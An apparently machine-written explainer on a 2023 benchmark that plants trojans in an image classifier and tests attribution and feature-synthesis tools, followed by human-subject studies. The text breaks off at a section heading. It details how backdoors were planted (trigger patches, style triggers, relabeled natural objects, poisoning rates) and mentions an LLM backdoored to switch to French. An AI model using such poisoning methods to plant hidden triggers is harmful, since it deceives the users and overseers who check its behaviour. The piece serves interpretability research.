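# Human-subject tests of whether feature visualization and attribution reveal planted trojans

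## Planted trojans and the twelve used in the 2023 benchmark

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Researchers have built many of these tools but have had more trouble determining which ones work well. One test is to plant a flaw in a network, run the tool on it, and see whether the tool's output reveals the flaw. Security researchers call this kind of planted flaw a trojan, or backdoor. It makes the network give a chosen wrong output when the input contains a particular feature.

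Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted twelve trojans in a network that labels photographs and tested twenty-five interpretability tools on it, sixteen from one family and nine from another.

The network is an image classifier. It takes in a picture's pixel values and outputs one number per class, roughly the probability that the picture belongs to that class. The class with the highest number becomes the label. The network computes these numbers with layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights that connect the neurons until the network's labels mostly match those in a large collection of labeled pictures, in this case ImageNet. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including bullfrog, wallet, goose and cellphone.

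The simplest of the twelve trojans makes the network label any photograph "bullfrog" if a small smiley-face emoji is pasted on it. The smiley is the trigger, the input feature that activates the trojan. Bullfrog is the target class, the wrong label that the trojan produces. Without the smiley, the network labels the photograph normally.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked out what an attacker needs for this. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, checks the result on a validation set (labeled pictures held back from training), and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some threshold *a*\*. A dishonest firm then has two conditions to meet:

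- The backdoored network's accuracy on the validation set is at least *a*\*, or the customer sends it back.
- For every input *x* that contains the trigger, the network outputs a label *l*(*x*) of the attacker's choosing, different from the label that an honestly trained network would output.

For the smiley trojan, the label *l*(*x*) is "bullfrog" for every image *x*. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this type of attack on a classifier for US street signs, using triggers such as a yellow Post-it note stuck to a stop sign. Accuracy on clean signs fell by less than one percent.

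### Why plant a flaw at all

When a tool produces a picture of stripes for some part of a network, researchers usually can't check whether the network relies on stripes, because they have no independent account of what it relies on. A planted trojan gives them a known answer to check against. Casper's team planted the link between the smiley and "bullfrog" themselves, so they know that a person who looks at a tool's output for "bullfrog" and picks the smiley from a set of options is correct.

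In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, Casper explained why the benchmark uses trojans. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why the team had not tested whether the tools could predict other things, such as how well a language model will do at mathematics or what a network's error will be on unseen data. Casper liked those ideas too, but said trojans are convenient because the experimenter can make the trigger almost anything. He added that plenty of tools already exist for showing which features make a vision network produce a given output, while hardly any exist for telling whether a network will be good at math. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of existing tools, but it covers only one of the things people might want interpretability to do. Casper and colleagues describe it as one way of gaining evidence about a tool's usefulness and warn against treating it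 as a perfect or sufficient measure.

Before the 2023 benchmark, *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2021) had used planted trojans as ground truth to evaluate seven explanation methods. Its triggers, planted in 36 models, varied in color, shape, texture, location and size. As far as Casper knew, the 2023 benchmark was the first to use trojans to test tools that construct images from scratch.

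A trojan is also a demanding test because the usual check on a classifier, measuring its accuracy on photographs held back from training, tends to miss it. None of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set has the smiley pasted on it, so the trojan is never triggered and accuracy barely changes. The customer in *BadNets* has the same problem, because the customer's validation set contains no Post-it notes.

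The argument that a ready-made dataset won't reveal the trojans is weaker for some of the twelve than for others. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, a call for entries to a later contest on the same network, says only that such flaws "usually" escape this kind of analysis. The qualification is justified because four of the triggers are everyday objects, such as a fork, that do appear in test photographs. The team relabeled about 1 in 1,500 training pictures for each of these four. If forks are equally common in the validation set, about 33 of its 50,000 photographs contain one, and at the fork trojan's success rate, the network would classify about ten of those as "cicada", the trojan's target class. Ten extra errors would not noticeably change the network's accuracy, but someone who checked every picture wrongly labeled "cicada" might notice the forks.

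### What each family of tools needs, and who judged it

The twenty-five tools differ in what a user must already have in hand.

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heat map over one input image that scores how much each pixel contributed to the model's output. If the network labels a photograph of a church "bullfrog" because a smiley has been pasted on it, a good map highlights the smiley. But a user who has never seen the trojan fire has no such photograph to give the tool, and a user with many mislabeled photographs that all contain a smiley hardly needs a heat map. Casper conceded on AXRP that anyone who can use these tools for debugging can do so because they already have data that exhibits the bug. In the benchmark, the team gave the attribution tools this advantage by supplying images that contained the trigger.

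Feature synthesis means constructing images that make a model produce a chosen output, without a dataset that already contains the feature sought. A synthesis tool can start with only the network and a target class, such as "bullfrog", and adjust an image until the output for that class is high. The image may then show something like a smiley, the trojan's trigger. It may also show a frog, a concern Filan raised in the interview, because the normal way to get the answer "bullfrog" is to show the network a bullfrog. Feature visualization is the branch of feature synthesis that optimizes an image to activate a chosen neuron strongly, and four of the nine synthesis tools belong to it. In one passage of the original paper, Casper and colleagues also use the term "feature visualization techniques" for the sixteen attribution tools, which make heat maps.

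The scoring differed too, and it is easy to get this wrong:

- A computer scored the attribution maps, by comparing each map with the known location of the trigger. Nobody in this benchmark was asked to read an attribution map.
- People judged the synthesized images. Survey participants looked at ten images from a tool and chose, from eight options, the one that the images resembled. An image-and-text model called CLIP also answered the same questions, as a possible cheap substitute for people.

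The 2023 benchmark includes human-subject results only for feature synthesis. Other studies tested whether people could spot a model's flaws from attribution maps.

### How the trojans went in

Casper's team started from a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network (a type of neural network suited to images). They finetuned it for two epochs, or two more passes over the ImageNet training set, with a small number of poisoned pictures mixed in. A poisoned picture contains the trigger and has the target class as its label.

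Nothing else about the training has to change. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, write out the quantity that such training minimizes as a sum of two parts,

loss on clean pictures with their true labels + loss on poisoned pictures with the target label,

where the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels it should give. Weights that only classify ordinary photographs well leave the second part high. Weights that do so and also answer "bullfrog" to a smiley bring both parts down, and training moves toward those.

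The team drew each target class at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the pairs look absurd. This is useful because survey participants would be unlikely to guess, without a tool, that a fork triggers "cicada". They could guess a link between forks and plates of food, which an ordinary network may well learn.

The trigger for a **patch trojan** is a small picture pasted over part of a photograph. The patches measured 64×64 pixels in photographs of 224×224, about a twelfth of the area, and the team pasted each one into 1 in every 3,000 training pictures. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million pictures, so the smiley patch went into roughly 430 of them. Each time, the team shifted the patch's colors a little, added pixel noise and chose a random location, so that the network would not learn a fixed block of pixels in one place. They also blurred the patch's edges, because a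 network could have learned to associate the unnaturally sharp borders of a pasted square with the bullfrog label and ignored the smiley.

**Style trojans** use style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the texture of another image while keeping its layout. The team repainted 1 in every 3,000 pictures, for example in the style of jellybeans, and gave them the target label. This trigger covers the whole picture and has no specific location, so only the patch trojans could be used to score attribution maps. Casper told AXRP that style transfer is hard to do consistently. Sometimes the style removes most of what was recognizable in the photograph, and sometimes it hardly shows, so the team tuned it to work well enough on average.

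For the **natural-feature trojans**, the trigger is an object already in the photograph, and Casper's team changed only the label. The method follows Wenger and colleagues, who wanted to study real objects as triggers without the labor of staging photographs; one earlier face-recognition dataset had apparently taken more than 3,000 of them. They noticed that public datasets already contain many pictures with two objects in them. If pictures of a table with a pencil on it are relabeled from "table" to "chair" and a model is trained on them, the pencil becomes a trigger. Casper's team ran a pretrained object detector over ImageNet to find pictures containing a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, and set the detector's threshold so that it picked out about 1 in 1,500 pictures for each object. They used only objects that are not ImageNet classes themselves.

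Eight of the twelve trojans are "universal", meaning the trigger works in a photograph of anything. The other four, two patches and two styles, each work only in one source class. For example, a green star makes the network label a picture of a wallet "orangutan" but should have no effect on a picture of a teapot. The team included these because some failures of real networks come from a combination of features rather than a single one. If the team had poisoned only wallets, the network could have learned the easier rule that a green star means "orangutan" in any picture. To penalize that rule, for every poisoned wallet the team also pasted the star on a picture from another class and left its label correct.

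### Why the triggers are things people can see and name

Casper and colleagues chose a visually varied set of trigger objects that members of the general public would recognize easily. They wanted to evaluate tools for human oversight, and they measured success by whether a person recognized the trigger. A person could not pick an invisible pattern of pixel noise out of a lineup of eight options. Much of the security literature focuses mainly on triggers that people cannot perceive, because attackers want to stay hidden.

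In the AXRP interview, Casper acknowledged that the benchmark used perceptible triggers mostly for convenience, and that this narrowed the range of trojans it could study. A large cartoon patch or a photograph made of jellybeans is not much like anything a real attacker would choose, or like a flaw that would arise by itself. Casper thought a benchmark with imperceptible triggers would be worth building, but it would need an automatic way to decide whether a synthesized feature matches the planted one, which is itself a hard problem.

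### How well the trojans took

The success rates below are from the published version of the paper. Each rate is the share of validation pictures with the trigger that the network assigned to the target class.

| Trigger | Type | Works in | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
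| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
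| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Patch and style trojans worked between 82% and 100% of the time, and natural-feature trojans between 31% and 43%. The rates for the four trojans with a single source class are probably less precise than they look. ImageNet has fifty validation images per class, and all four rates are multiples of 2%, so the 82% for wood grain most likely means 41 of 50 ladle images. A few images more or fewer would change that rate noticeably, but this noise is far too small to explain the gap between natural-feature trojans and the others.

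The natural-feature trojans had twice as many poisoned pictures relative to the training set, so a shortage of them isn't the explanation either. Casper offered two explanations on AXRP. The object detector was imperfect, so some of the relabeled pictures presumably had no fork and some pictures with forks kept their true labels. Forks also vary in shape, orientation and position, while the smiley is always the same apart from some noise. If the same detector chose the validation pictures, its errors could also affect the measurement, because some of the recorded failures may be pictures without a fork.

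The second explanation is slightly at odds with Wenger and colleagues, who assumed that instances of one object look fairly consistent and reported that their experiments supported this. But they searched for objects that would make good triggers because they appear often and alongside many other classes, whereas Casper's team chose objects that the public could name and accepted whatever success rate resulted. Casper's team still considers these four possibly the most realistic of the twelve, because a network that learns from mislabeled photographs to associate forks with cicadas is doing much the same thing as any ImageNet network that associates forks with food.

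Planting the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on clean validation pictures by 2.9 percentage points. By the standard of *BadNets* that is a rather clumsy backdoor, and a customer who knew the original network's accuracy might well have rejected this one. The drop matters little for testing tools, since it doesn't indicate what the trigger is. The twelve trojans in the table may not account for all of it, because the same network carried four more natural-feature trojans, which the team kept secret for the competition described in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Because of this secrecy, when Filan asked in May 2023 where one could look through the poisoned pictures to see how fork-like or jellybean-like they were, Casper had not yet released a set of examples. He was also withholding the planting code, because the choice of object detector would have given contestants a clue.

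In an earlier preprint of the paper, Casper and colleagues reported somewhat better results, with all but one of the natural-feature trojans fooling the network on at least 40% of source images and overall accuracy falling by less than 2 points. In the published table, only one of these, the donut, passes 40%. Both versions put the patch and style trojans at 80% or better. The published rates are the ones to use, and *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) repeats all twelve unchanged. They matter for reading any tool's score on these trojans. The fork works on less than a third of images and the smiley on nearly all of them, so a tool that misses the fork has missed a much weaker association.

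## Attribution maps scored against the trigger's location

The sixteen attribution tools had the easier half of the 2023 benchmark, because Casper's team gave them photographs with the trigger already pasted in. A tool only had to mark where the trigger was. Occlusion, an old and simple method, did this well. How badly the other fifteen did depends a good deal on the scoring. *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), the first preprint of the benchmark, measured the distance between each map and the trigger's true location. The published paper used correlation instead, and the main finding about the other fifteen changed.

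### The sixteen methods

Casper and colleagues took all their tools from Captum, a free library for PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Captum*, describe the library as a collection of gradient-based and perturbation-based algorithms. A gradient method uses the network's weights to calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Without examining the weights, a perturbation method changes part of the picture, runs the network again and records how much the output changed.

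The published paper reports ten gradient methods and six perturbation methods, but its text names only nine of the gradient methods. The tenth, DeepLIFT SHAP, appears in the labels on the results figure. Captum's *API Reference* lists the same sixteen as its methods for attributing an output to the input, so the team seems to have tested every such method in the library.

### How gradient methods score a pixel

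Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for one class, say "bullfrog", when the input is the image *x*, and let *x*ᵢ be the value of pixel *i*. Plain saliency scores the pixel by the size of the derivative:

saliencyᵢ(*x*) = | ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ |

A pixel gets a high score if brightening it very slightly would raise or lower the "bullfrog" output a lot. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* presents this as a linear approximation. Close to the image *x*, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixel values, and the derivatives are the weights.

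But a derivative only describes the effect of tiny changes. Suppose someone fades a smiley into a photograph of a church. The "bullfrog" output climbs steadily from 0 to 1 until the smiley is half visible, then stays at 1. Once the smiley is fully visible, making it slightly fainter changes nothing, so the derivative is zero. Its saliency score is therefore zero too, even though the smiley alone caused the label.

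Integrated gradients is a repair for this. It adds up the derivatives along a path from a reference image *x*′ to the real image:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

The network's input is the reference at α = 0, the real image at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. In practice, the computer averages the derivative over a series of steps along this path. In the church example, with the smiley-free photograph as the reference, the derivative with respect to the smiley's strength is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1. Multiplying that by the change in the smiley's strength, also 1, gives the smiley a score of 1, which accounts for the output's full rise from 0 to 1. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

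The method requires the user to choose a reference. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, note that the usual choice is an image of zeros and that the method's performance depends on the choice. If the reference is black, for example, the term *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ in the formula is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so the black eyes of an emoji get no attribution however much the network relies on them.

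The other eight gradient methods are variations. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution discard negative signals during the backward pass through the network. Guided GradCAM multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a coarser map from a late layer. GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP compare the image with one or more references. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward, layer by layer, to the pixels.

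### How perturbation methods score a pixel

Occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced about a decade before the benchmark, needs no calculus. In the earlier example of the church with a smiley pasted on it, the network's output for "bullfrog" might be 0.95.

1. Cover a small rectangle in the top left corner with a plain color and run the network on the result. If the rectangle hides only sky, the output might be 0.94, a drop of 0.01.
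2. Slide the rectangle along by a fixed step and run the network again. Continue until the rectangle has been everywhere in the picture.
3. When the rectangle hides most of the smiley, the output might fall to 0.30, a drop of 0.65.
4. Score each pixel by the average drop over all the rectangles that covered it.

Occluding a 224×224-pixel photograph with a 32×32-pixel rectangle, moved 16 pixels at a time, takes 169 runs of the network, whereas saliency needs a single backward pass. Casper's team does not give the rectangle's size in its account of the method, though the size probably matters. A rectangle about as large as the trigger can cover it completely, while a much smaller one might leave enough of the smiley visible for the network to keep classifying the photograph as "bullfrog".

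LIME makes many copies of the image, each with a different random set of regions switched off, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, that predicts the output from which regions were on, and uses the weights as attribution scores. Shapley value sampling starts from a reference and adds the regions or pixels of the real image one at a time in random order, recording how much the output changes at each addition. It repeats this for many orders and averages the changes for each region or pixel, so the score reflects its effect when combined with different parts of the image.

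KernelSHAP uses LIME's procedure to estimate Shapley values. Feature ablation replaces pixels or groups of pixels with a reference value, and feature permutation swaps their values between images in a batch.

### The published result

Casper's team used only the patch trojans for this test. They took 100 photographs, none from the trojan's target class, and pasted in the triggers. For each photograph, they made a mask with a 1 at every pixel of the patch and a 0 everywhere else. Each tool produced a map with values between −1 and 1, and the team computed the pixel-by-pixel Pearson correlation between the map and the mask. They did this for the trojaned ResNet50 and for VGG19, an older convolutional network with the same patch trojans.

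Because the mask contains only ones and zeros, the correlation has a simple form. If *p* is the fraction of the image that the patch covers,

*r* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × (mean of the map inside the patch − mean outside) / (standard deviation of the map)

A 64×64 patch covers 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels, so *p* is 0.082 and the square root is 0.27. A tool scores well if its map's average attribution is much higher inside the patch than outside, relative to the map's overall variation.

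For comparison, the team ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It doesn't use the network, so its map can't show what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues had made the same comparison in 2018. In *EIS IV*, a blog post about the benchmark and the wider literature, Casper infers from their pictures that some attribution maps miss what seems important in an image, and that those that highlight it don't look obviously better than an edge detector's.

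Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods beat it modestly on average: saliency, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling. The paper plots the correlations but has no table of their values. The team warns that some of the paper's example maps are misleading because the team cut off the highest values before displaying them.

The ranking below occlusion isn't very reliable. In an intermediate revision, which already used correlation, Casper and colleagues named GradientSHAP as the method that did slightly better than the edge detector on average. GradientSHAP is not on the published list of five, and they singled out none of those five in the revision.

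In the published list, five of the six perturbation methods beat the edge detector at least on average, but only one of the ten gradient methods, Saliency, did. The signs of the attribution scores may partly explain this. Yang and colleagues point out that scores often alternate between positive and negative across an image, and that researchers differ over whether to keep the signs or take absolute values. If positive and negative scores cancel inside the patch, the mean there is close to zero, and so is the correlation. Saliency is also the one gradient method that researchers commonly report as absolute values. This explanation fits the result, but Casper's team did not test it.

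### The same kind of maps under a different score

The preprint of February 2023 used the same sixteen tools and again 100 images, but scored each map by its mean L1 distance from the mask:

L1 = (1/*N*) × Σ | map value at pixel *i* − mask value at pixel *i* |

where *N* is the number of pixels and a lower score is better. This time the team had two baselines, the edge detector and a blank map of zeros. Most tools beat the edge detector most of the time, whereas in the published paper most struggle to beat it at all. Yet most lost to the blank map almost every time. Occlusion was again the exception. The preprint describes it as the only method that "frequently" beat the blank map, while Casper put it more strongly in *EIS IV* and wrote that it did so consistently.

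A map can easily score worse than a blank one, so this result is less damning than it sounds. A blank map is wrong only on the patch, so its error is 4,096/50,176, or 0.082. Relative to the blank, positive values inside the patch reduce a map's error, while any nonzero values outside increase it. Because the area outside is 11.25 times as large, a map beats the blank only if its average value inside the patch is more than 11.25 times its average absolute value outside. The following invented maps show how different kinds of error affect the two scores.

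| Map | Mean L1 error (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere (blank) | 0.082 | Undefined |
| 0.2 everywhere | 0.249 | Undefined |
| 1 on half of the patch, 0 elsewhere | 0.041 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 on the patch, 0.05 elsewhere | 0.087 | 1.00 |
| 1 on the patch, 0.2 elsewhere | 0.184 | 1.00 |
| Half the patch pixels +0.5, half −0.5, 0 elsewhere | 0.082 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 on the patch, 0 elsewhere | 0.041 | 1.00 |

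Neither the blank map nor the uniform map of 0.2 contains any information about the trigger, yet the uniform map's L1 error is three times the blank map's. Correlation can't rank either map because it divides by the map's standard deviation, which is zero when all the values are the same. When the team switched to correlation, they therefore had to drop the blank baseline and the preprint's most striking finding, which relied on it.

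The map with 0.5 on the patch and 0.05 elsewhere picks out the trigger perfectly and has a correlation of 1, yet its L1 distance is worse than the blank map's. The 0.05 values across the rest of the image add to the L1 distance but don't lower the correlation, because adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

The use of L1 probably also explains why the edge detector looked so weak in the preprint. An edge detector marks lines all over a photograph, on windows, branches and roof tiles, and every line outside the patch increases its L1 error. A tool whose map is close to zero nearly everywhere has a low L1 error, whether or not it has found the trigger. Faint maps have no such advantage under correlation. The change of metric may not account for the whole difference, since the preprint and the published paper also report somewhat different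 figures for the trojaned network itself.

In the preprint, Casper and colleagues defended the blank map as an undemanding baseline, saying that a tool could beat it by highlighting a single pixel under the trigger and nothing else. Such a map would indeed win, by one part in 4,096. The blank map is easy to beat if a tool marks a few pixels and leaves the rest at zero, but hard to beat if the tool spreads small values over the whole image, because success then depends more on suppressing the background than on finding the smiley.

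The last two maps in the table are active only on the patch and differ only in their signs. The map with mixed signs has zero correlation and the same L1 error as a blank map, while the map with the signs removed has perfect correlation. Anyone comparing gradient methods with perturbation methods needs to know whether each tool's output was signed, because removing the signs after attribution can move a map from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

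Occlusion ranked first under both metrics and against all the baselines, so its lead doesn't depend on these choices. The results for the other fifteen do depend on them, and whether most tools clearly beat an edge detector, or did so barely or not at all, has changed over the benchmark's history.

### From a low score to a useless map

A tool with a poor score may still help someone find a trojan. Casper's team wrote in the preprint that a map need not highlight exactly the trigger's footprint to suggest to a person that the trigger matters. The half-patch map in the table has a correlation of only 0.69, but someone who saw half of a smiley highlighted on a church wall would know where to look. A map that highlighted just a quarter of the patch would correlate at 0.48 and might help just as much.

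Another problem with the mask is that it assumes the network uses the entire patch. The network may have learned to react to the smiley's eyes and mouth and ignore most of the yellow. An accurate map would then mark the eyes and mouth, and the benchmark would count every unmarked yellow pixel as a mistake. The patches' blurred edges make this slightly worse, because the outermost pixels barely show the trigger.

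Lin and colleagues had noticed this problem in their earlier trojan study and designed a second kind of test to address it. They drew a box around the region a map highlighted most, replaced the pixels inside with those from the original, trigger-free photograph, and checked whether the network went back to the correct label. If it did, the map had found the part that caused the wrong label, however much of the full trigger it overlapped. A box around the whole picture would pass this test trivially, so they also measured how much the repaired image still differed from the original and how well the box matched the true trigger area.

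One of their examples shows a clear failure. A network labels any photograph "tench", a kind of fish, when a yellow square appears in the bottom right corner. When they put the square on a photograph of a harvester in a field, the map highlighted the hay, which would have misled anyone relying on it to find the trigger.

Yang and colleagues use a finer version of the repair test. They replace the highest-scoring pixels one by one with pixels from the clean photograph, up to a fixed share of the image. They then measure how far the output for the trojan's target class falls and how far the output for the true class recovers. They measure both because a map could pick out pixels that disrupt the target class without being the trigger, and replacing those pixels would lower the target class's output without restoring the true class's.

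These repair tests measure what the network relies on more directly than overlap does, but they still don't involve a person. A map that marks only the eyes might pass, yet a user might not recognize a smiley from it. A map with almost perfect overlap shows the user where the trigger is, but the user still has to work out whether the color, the shape or the drawing as a whole matters.

Casper's pessimism about attribution rests mainly on a different argument, which no score in this benchmark could refute. In *EIS IV* he argues that an attribution map can only describe what a network responds to in an input somebody already has, and that looking through the inputs the network gets wrong would reveal much the same thing. He knew of no papers that had compared the two methods directly. He gave one exception, a 2022 project by Ziegler and colleagues in which maps over the words of a text helped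 people alter the text until it fooled a language classifier. This took a lot of human work and only explored texts similar to those the team already had.

### Whether occlusion's lead holds up elsewhere

The test favored occlusion because each trigger was a single compact square, and occlusion works by covering compact rectangles. Casper and colleagues caution that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. If a photograph contained two smileys, for example, covering either one would leave the other to set off the trojan, so the output would hardly drop and both would get low scores. Similarly, if a photograph were repainted in a jellybean texture, covering one rectangle would leave most of the texture visible. The benchmark scored attribution maps only on the patch trojans, so it did not test occlusion on triggers like these.

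The team also wrote that, as far as they knew, no earlier evaluation of attribution on debugging tasks had included occlusion, so they had no result to compare with theirs. But Lin and colleagues had tested occlusion on trojaned networks two years before, along with feature ablation, LIME and four gradient methods. Six of the seven failed to highlight the trigger completely. The one that succeeded was "model-free", meaning that it needs no access to the network's internals. Of the seven, only occlusion, feature ablation and LIME fit this description. The earlier study therefore supports the advantage of perturbation over gradients, but less clearly that of occlusion in particular.

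Newer work has done little to settle the ranking. Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on backdoored networks, with both visible and invisible triggers, but excluded occlusion, LIME and SHAP because they considered perturbation methods unreliable and computationally demanding. Their ranking therefore omits most of the family that did best in the 2023 benchmark and can't confirm or overturn occlusion's lead. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a collection of small tests with known answers, which its developers built because attribution methods often give conflicting scores for the same model. That motivation is consistent with the disagreement among the sixteen tools, but the collection doesn't establish that occlusion would again do best on planted patches.

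The most recent evidence comes from language models and concerns internal features instead of pixels. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on models with a planted backdoor that makes them switch to French. The researchers scored each internal feature by multiplying its activation by its gradient, a quick estimate of the effect of removing it, and then intervened on features directly. In late layers, a feature could score high because it helped produce the French text, even though changing it did not control the backdoor. Occlusion is less prone to this kind of error than gradient methods because it covers the pixels and runs the network again.

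## What people learn from attribution maps of flawed models

Casper's team scored attribution maps by computer, so their benchmark can't tell whether a person would find a trojan by looking at one. Other researchers have shown people maps of flawed models, but they set them quite different tasks. With the smiley network, for example, a person might have to do any of these:

- Notice that the network is flawed, and refuse to approve it for use.
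- Name the feature responsible, in this case the smiley.
- Predict the network's output for a new picture, such as a church with a smiley on it.

A person can distrust a network without recognizing the smiley's role, or recognize it without distrusting the network. For example, someone may distrust a network because its maps look messy and have no idea that a smiley is involved, or may know about the smiley and approve the network anyway.

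The results also depend on what else people could see. A map is useful only if people do better with it than with something simpler, such as the network's predictions alone or a few example pictures. A map can only highlight what is in the picture, so the flaw has to be visible there.

Most of these studies used a spurious cue, a feature such as a background or a hospital tag that accompanies one class in the training pictures but has nothing to do with it. The labels stay correct, but the network learns to use the cue as a shortcut. None of the studies planted a trojan by mislabeling pictures, as Casper's team did.

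### Noticing that something is wrong

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin ran an early test of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf. Graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course judged the classifier from ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labeled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labeled "husky", and judged it again after seeing explanations of those predictions. Their trust dropped substantially after the explanations, although the snow had been visible in the photographs from the start. But the sample was small, and because the explanations always came second, part of the drop may come from having had longer to think.

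In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. To make a flawed classifier, the team replaced the background of every training picture with a scene assigned to the dog's breed, so every beagle stood in a canyon and every pug on a highway. Participants saw pictures with these same backgrounds, along with the predicted breeds and one kind of attribution map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the classifier was ready to sell.

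With plain gradient maps, the average rating fell from 3.88 for a sound classifier to 2.35 for the flawed one. With SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture, it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With integrated gradients it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05.

Adebayo's team concluded that people failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the predicted labels. This fits the results for another classifier in the study, trained on random labels, which participants firmly rejected because its predictions were wrong. For the background flaw, the conclusion seems too negative about gradient maps and SmoothGrad, because whichever map they saw, most participants said it had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected.

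However, no group saw the predictions alone, so it is unclear how much of the drop the maps caused. A beagle pasted into a canyon looks odd even without an attribution map. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) make the same complaint about another dataset of cut-out objects on new backgrounds, where the artificial look makes the background easy to suspect.

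Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing group. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and again asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The planted cues were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The team counted a model as flawed only if adding the cue to pictures of other classes moved the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. In its behavior, such a model comes close to a trojaned one. The team warned some participants about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

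| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad had some effect, since people with its maps rated the flawed model 3 and people with predictions alone rated it 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so it means the testers were undecided and had not caught the flaw. The warning did not change the SmoothGrad group's median rating. Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV concept scores rejected the flawed model. TCAV measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept the user defines with example pictures, so someone must suspect the tag before TCAV can test for it.

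These ratings may understate how many people noticed a problem. When Sixt's team piloted the same kind of question, participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

### When the map has nothing to show, or shows too much

Adebayo and colleagues don't say whether the dog pictures in their 2022 study contained the planted cue. If the pictures lacked it, the maps had nothing to highlight. The researchers advise practitioners to use pictures that contain the suspected cue and to compute the map for the class that the cue points to. Casper's team gave the attribution tools such pictures, but a user looking for an unknown trojan has to find them first.

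*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to tell sheep from cows, with a red patch planted in training pictures of sheep. The classifier then labeled a sheep without a patch "cow". A map of that photograph could not reveal the cause, because the cause was the missing patch. The researchers found it by tracing the error back to influential training pictures and mapping those instead. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a model that classifies whether a person is smiling has learned to use a watermark. Several of its maps highlight the watermark, but one highlights the person's mouth, as a map of a sound model might, so a user who saw only that map would have no reason to suspect a flaw.

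Maps can also highlight features the model doesn't use. Adebayo's team compared SmoothGrad maps of dog pictures containing the tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. So people can't safely conclude from a highlighted tag that the model uses it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful in its response to Adebayo's team, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It supports this with a computed score, so it is unclear whether a person would spot the difference.

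### Naming the feature responsible

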